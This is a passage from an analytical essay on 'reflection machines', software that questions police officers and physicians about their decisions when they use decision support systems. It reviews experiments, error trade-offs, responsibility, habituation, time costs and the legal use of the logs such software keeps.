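A similar program was earlier called a "falsification machine." *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine* (Venhuizen, 2022), also a bachelor's thesis, uses the newer name, "reflection machine," because "falsification" suggests an attempt to prove the user wrong. A police trainee who heard about the idea under its old name had said it felt like a criticising machine.

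Venhuizen studied *preventive frisking*, in which Dutch police may search people in a designated area without suspecting them individually. Nine students and five police officers watched short clips of pedestrians and decided whether to frisk a highlighted person. A program then displayed a question about how certain they were, a statistic about the local population or a summary of their own earlier decisions, and let them change their answer. Half the participants were told that software had selected the pedestrians, but the study used no real decision support system.

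Officers and students both ranked the questions about certainty as the most relevant, and their favourite was a version of "Are you sure?". Venhuizen had expected the opposite, because these questions contain no new information. Perhaps, as the thesis also suggests, people like questions that let them confirm what they already think.

The officers saw about 90 questions and notices and changed their response only four times, once probably by mistake. In one of the other three cases, a notice misled an officer who had decided not to frisk a person walking down some stairs and doing nothing unusual. He changed his answer to yes after reading that 95% of weapon carriers in this population carry luggage. Participants had also read an invented figure that 70 in every 100 people there owned a weapon, and another notice in the study said that 90% of all passers-by had luggage. Together, these figures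 mean that luggage raises the chance that someone has a weapon from 70% to only about 74%. Researchers who counted changed answers as a sign of reflection would have recorded this case as a success.

### Experiments on question framing and delay

Other researchers have tested parts of the idea in published experiments, all before 2025. Fischer and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Danry and colleagues turned explanations into questions. Participants read, "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" instead of a statement that the patient has flu because of a headache. The questions made people better at judging whether the information was logically valid. That skill is useful, but a physician can recognise a bad argument and still choose the wrong diagnosis, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

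Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to force people to think for themselves by showing the software's explanation only after a delay, on request, or once they had made a decision. According to Fischer and colleagues, this reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and participants reported more mental effort and liked these arrangements less. Fischer notes in a 2024 blog post, *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, that the most effective versions were also the least popular. If that holds for reflection machines, Venhuizen's rankings are a poor guide to which questions to use, and a hospital that chose the questions its staff liked might choose less effective ones, such as "Are you sure?"

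Showing physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis had a different effect in a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues, which Fischer and colleagues also describe. It did little to improve their accuracy, but they valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions. Greater confidence doesn't help a patient if the diagnosis is no better, and it could make a physician less willing to seek a second opinion.

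None of these experiments tested a complete reflection machine with experts who faced the consequences of their decisions. Liu and Wu came closer with their disagreement prompt, but they used it to tell physicians to verify the information instead of asking them about the patient.

### Pressure on experts who are right

Another problem is that the correctness module questions every expert who overrides the decision support system, including those who are right to do so, but never questions an expert who defers to it. Its designers reason that a system good enough for healthcare, a heavily regulated field, should be as close to the truth as we can get. The module therefore treats disagreement as a sign that the expert may be wrong.

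Whether this reduces errors depends on who changes their mind. Let *s* be the share of disagreements in which the system is right. Suppose the question leads a fraction *w* of the experts who are wrong to switch to the system's answer, along with a fraction *r* of those who are right. On a yes-or-no question, the module prevents more errors than it causes only if

*s* × *w* > (1 − *s*) × *r*

In the earlier worked example, the system flagged 945 patients whom the expert had cleared, and it was right about 90 of them and wrong about 855. Questioning the expert about these patients would reduce errors only if the expert were more than 9.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

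The calculation assumes that the expert responds by switching. If she checks further instead, the question does much less harm, and in that example a check was worthwhile for every patient she had cleared and the system had flagged. So the wording of the question matters. Asking the radiologist "The software sees a bleed. Are you sure?" encourages her to give in, while asking "Was this strip there on last year's scan?" directs her to evidence that could support either answer.

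The designers reply that a reflection machine should involve the user more without systematically steering her towards or away from the system's answer. Their prototype asks a question after every decision, whether or not she accepted the recommendation. They intend the differential module for cases where the system's answer isn't the best one, which they presume are rare. They add that a good question should reassure an expert who is right, as when the GP asks about fever, learns that the child has one and keeps the diagnosis of flu.

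These replies defend the idea better than they defend the prototype. The designers acknowledge that its questions might nudge users towards the system's answer or the statistically likely one. Testing a reflection machine would therefore require counting both the errors it corrects and the errors it causes. Van Eerdt cites a 1999 study in which consulting a diagnostic system changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 6%. A reflection machine would be useful if it reduced the 6% without reducing the 12% by as much.

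### What a question adds to knowledge and control

Questions could affect the knowledge condition for responsibility in a way that explanations often don't, if they reach experts without misleading them. Some philosophers would partly excuse a tired radiologist who knew that thin bleeds are easy to miss but didn't think of it at the time. Reading a question about thin bleeds brings it to mind and removes that excuse. "Are you sure?" has much less effect, because it doesn't identify anything she might have overlooked.

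No question of this kind can show her why the system flagged the strip. Haselager and colleagues hope that a reflection machine will make decision support less opaque, but a question based on symptoms doesn't show how the system reached its output. A question based on an explanation of the output has the weaknesses of that explanation. Fischer and colleagues point out that two explanation methods can rank the same features differently, and they suggest asking the user which feature is more relevant. This acknowledges the uncertainty, but it leaves the user to resolve a conflict that the researchers couldn't resolve with their own methods.

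Questions about missing evidence are more useful because they can give the user another option. Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' example, could only follow his software or override it. A prompt to call one of April's referees would have given him a third option. A similar prompt could lead the surgeon to order a scan. This would give her more control because she could act on evidence beyond the two opinions, provided she had the time and authority to do so. If the hospital won't pay for the scan or allows her only ten seconds a patient, the question makes her aware of a risk that she can't reduce. She may then be blamed because she knew about the risk, though the blame would be unfair because she lacked control over it.

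Some early arguments for the idea blur this distinction. Van Eerdt expected users who had answered a question to feel more in control because they "cannot claim that they only listened" to the system. But if the question was irrelevant or the user had no means of answering it, she loses that excuse without gaining any control. She now looks as if she made a considered choice, and may even feel that she did, like the participants in the drone experiment who had several useless options.

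Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection machine brings its designers into the decision, which could create new culpability gaps. Suppose a question about last year's scan leads the radiologist to abandon a correct answer. She can blame the question, its designers can say it recommended nothing, and the makers of the decision support system can say their product had nothing to do with it. Haselager and colleagues reply that designers should keep the machine simple enough that it doesn't become another black box. That would help an investigator find out why a question appeared, but it might also make the questions more repetitive.

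### Habituation and time

People stop responding to messages they see too often, as Skitka's students may have done with the "Verify" reminder. The prototype's designers expect the same to happen if a reflection machine keeps asking similar questions. They suggest that it could ask only when the user seems to have missed an important fact or not to have thought enough, for example because she accepted the recommendation very quickly.

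Speed is an unreliable sign of how carefully someone decided. An experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds for an obviously normal scan, while a distracted one may take a minute. Users could also learn to wait before clicking to avoid being questioned. Asking questions only when an important fact conflicts with the decision avoids both problems, but its success depends on how well the program identifies important facts. Fischer also suggests fitting questions to the user. A novice might benefit from questions about how the evidence supports the output, and an experienced physician from questions that help her decide independently.

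Answering even a good question takes time. Haselager and colleagues propose using reflection machines in assessments for disability benefits, of which the Dutch social security institute performed 155,900 in 2020. One extra minute per assessment would add about 2,600 hours a year. That may be worthwhile if it prevents enough wrong refusals, but those hours would otherwise go to other claimants. In an emergency department, the delay could harm the patient directly. One of Venhuizen's officers similarly objected that police often have to decide quickly and that his training had taught him not to stray too far from his first thought.

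Fischer and colleagues answer that effort is an unavoidable part of critical reflection, and that designers have to find the right balance. Venhuizen's participants mostly didn't mind the number of questions. Only one officer wanted fewer, and he was neutral by the end. But they used the program once, in an experiment, which is weak evidence of how they would feel after a year. Venhuizen mentions another student's suggestion that a reflection machine may be better suited to training than to live decisions. Trainees have more time, and a misleading question wouldn't lead to a real search or operation. But a machine used only in training couldn't catch an error in a real case.

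### When the answers become evidence

A reflection machine could also produce a detailed record of how an expert made up her mind, and some versions depend on such a record. Haselager and colleagues suggest that the program might use the physician's reflection time, decision style and past decisions. Venhuizen's summaries of earlier choices required the program to track whom each officer had frisked. Venhuizen considers this an advantage because officers who explain their decisions become more transparent to the public.

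The same record could be used against them. Suppose the radiologist overrides the flag, reads a question about last year's scan, and clicks "keep my answer" after four seconds. If the man turns out to have a bleed, his lawyer can show that she had two warnings and how briefly she considered the second. She may have needed only four seconds because she had already compared the scans, but the log wouldn't show that. After the injury, that question would stand out, and it would be easy to forget how many others she had answered that day, nearly all of them false alarms.

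A record could equally protect her. If she writes that the strip looks the same as it did a year ago and is probably calcium, she has an explanation for the patient and evidence that she took care. Bernstein's mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice, and they might be similarly lenient towards one who had answered the program's question, though his experiments didn't test this. The protection depends on whether the program lets her give a reason, because a log of only clicks and times would count against a careful expert as much as a careless one.

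Experts who expect the log to be used against them also have a reason to answer defensively. The radiologist might report a bleed she doesn't believe in because it is safer to have a record of following the program, or she might write the same standard sentence under every question. A hospital could reduce this pressure by using response times only to improve the questions, not to discipline radiologists. It could keep her written reasons with the scan, where the patient and an investigator can read them. In many countries a court could still order the hospital to hand over the rest of the log, so the hospital should tell its radiologists what the program stores before they start using it.
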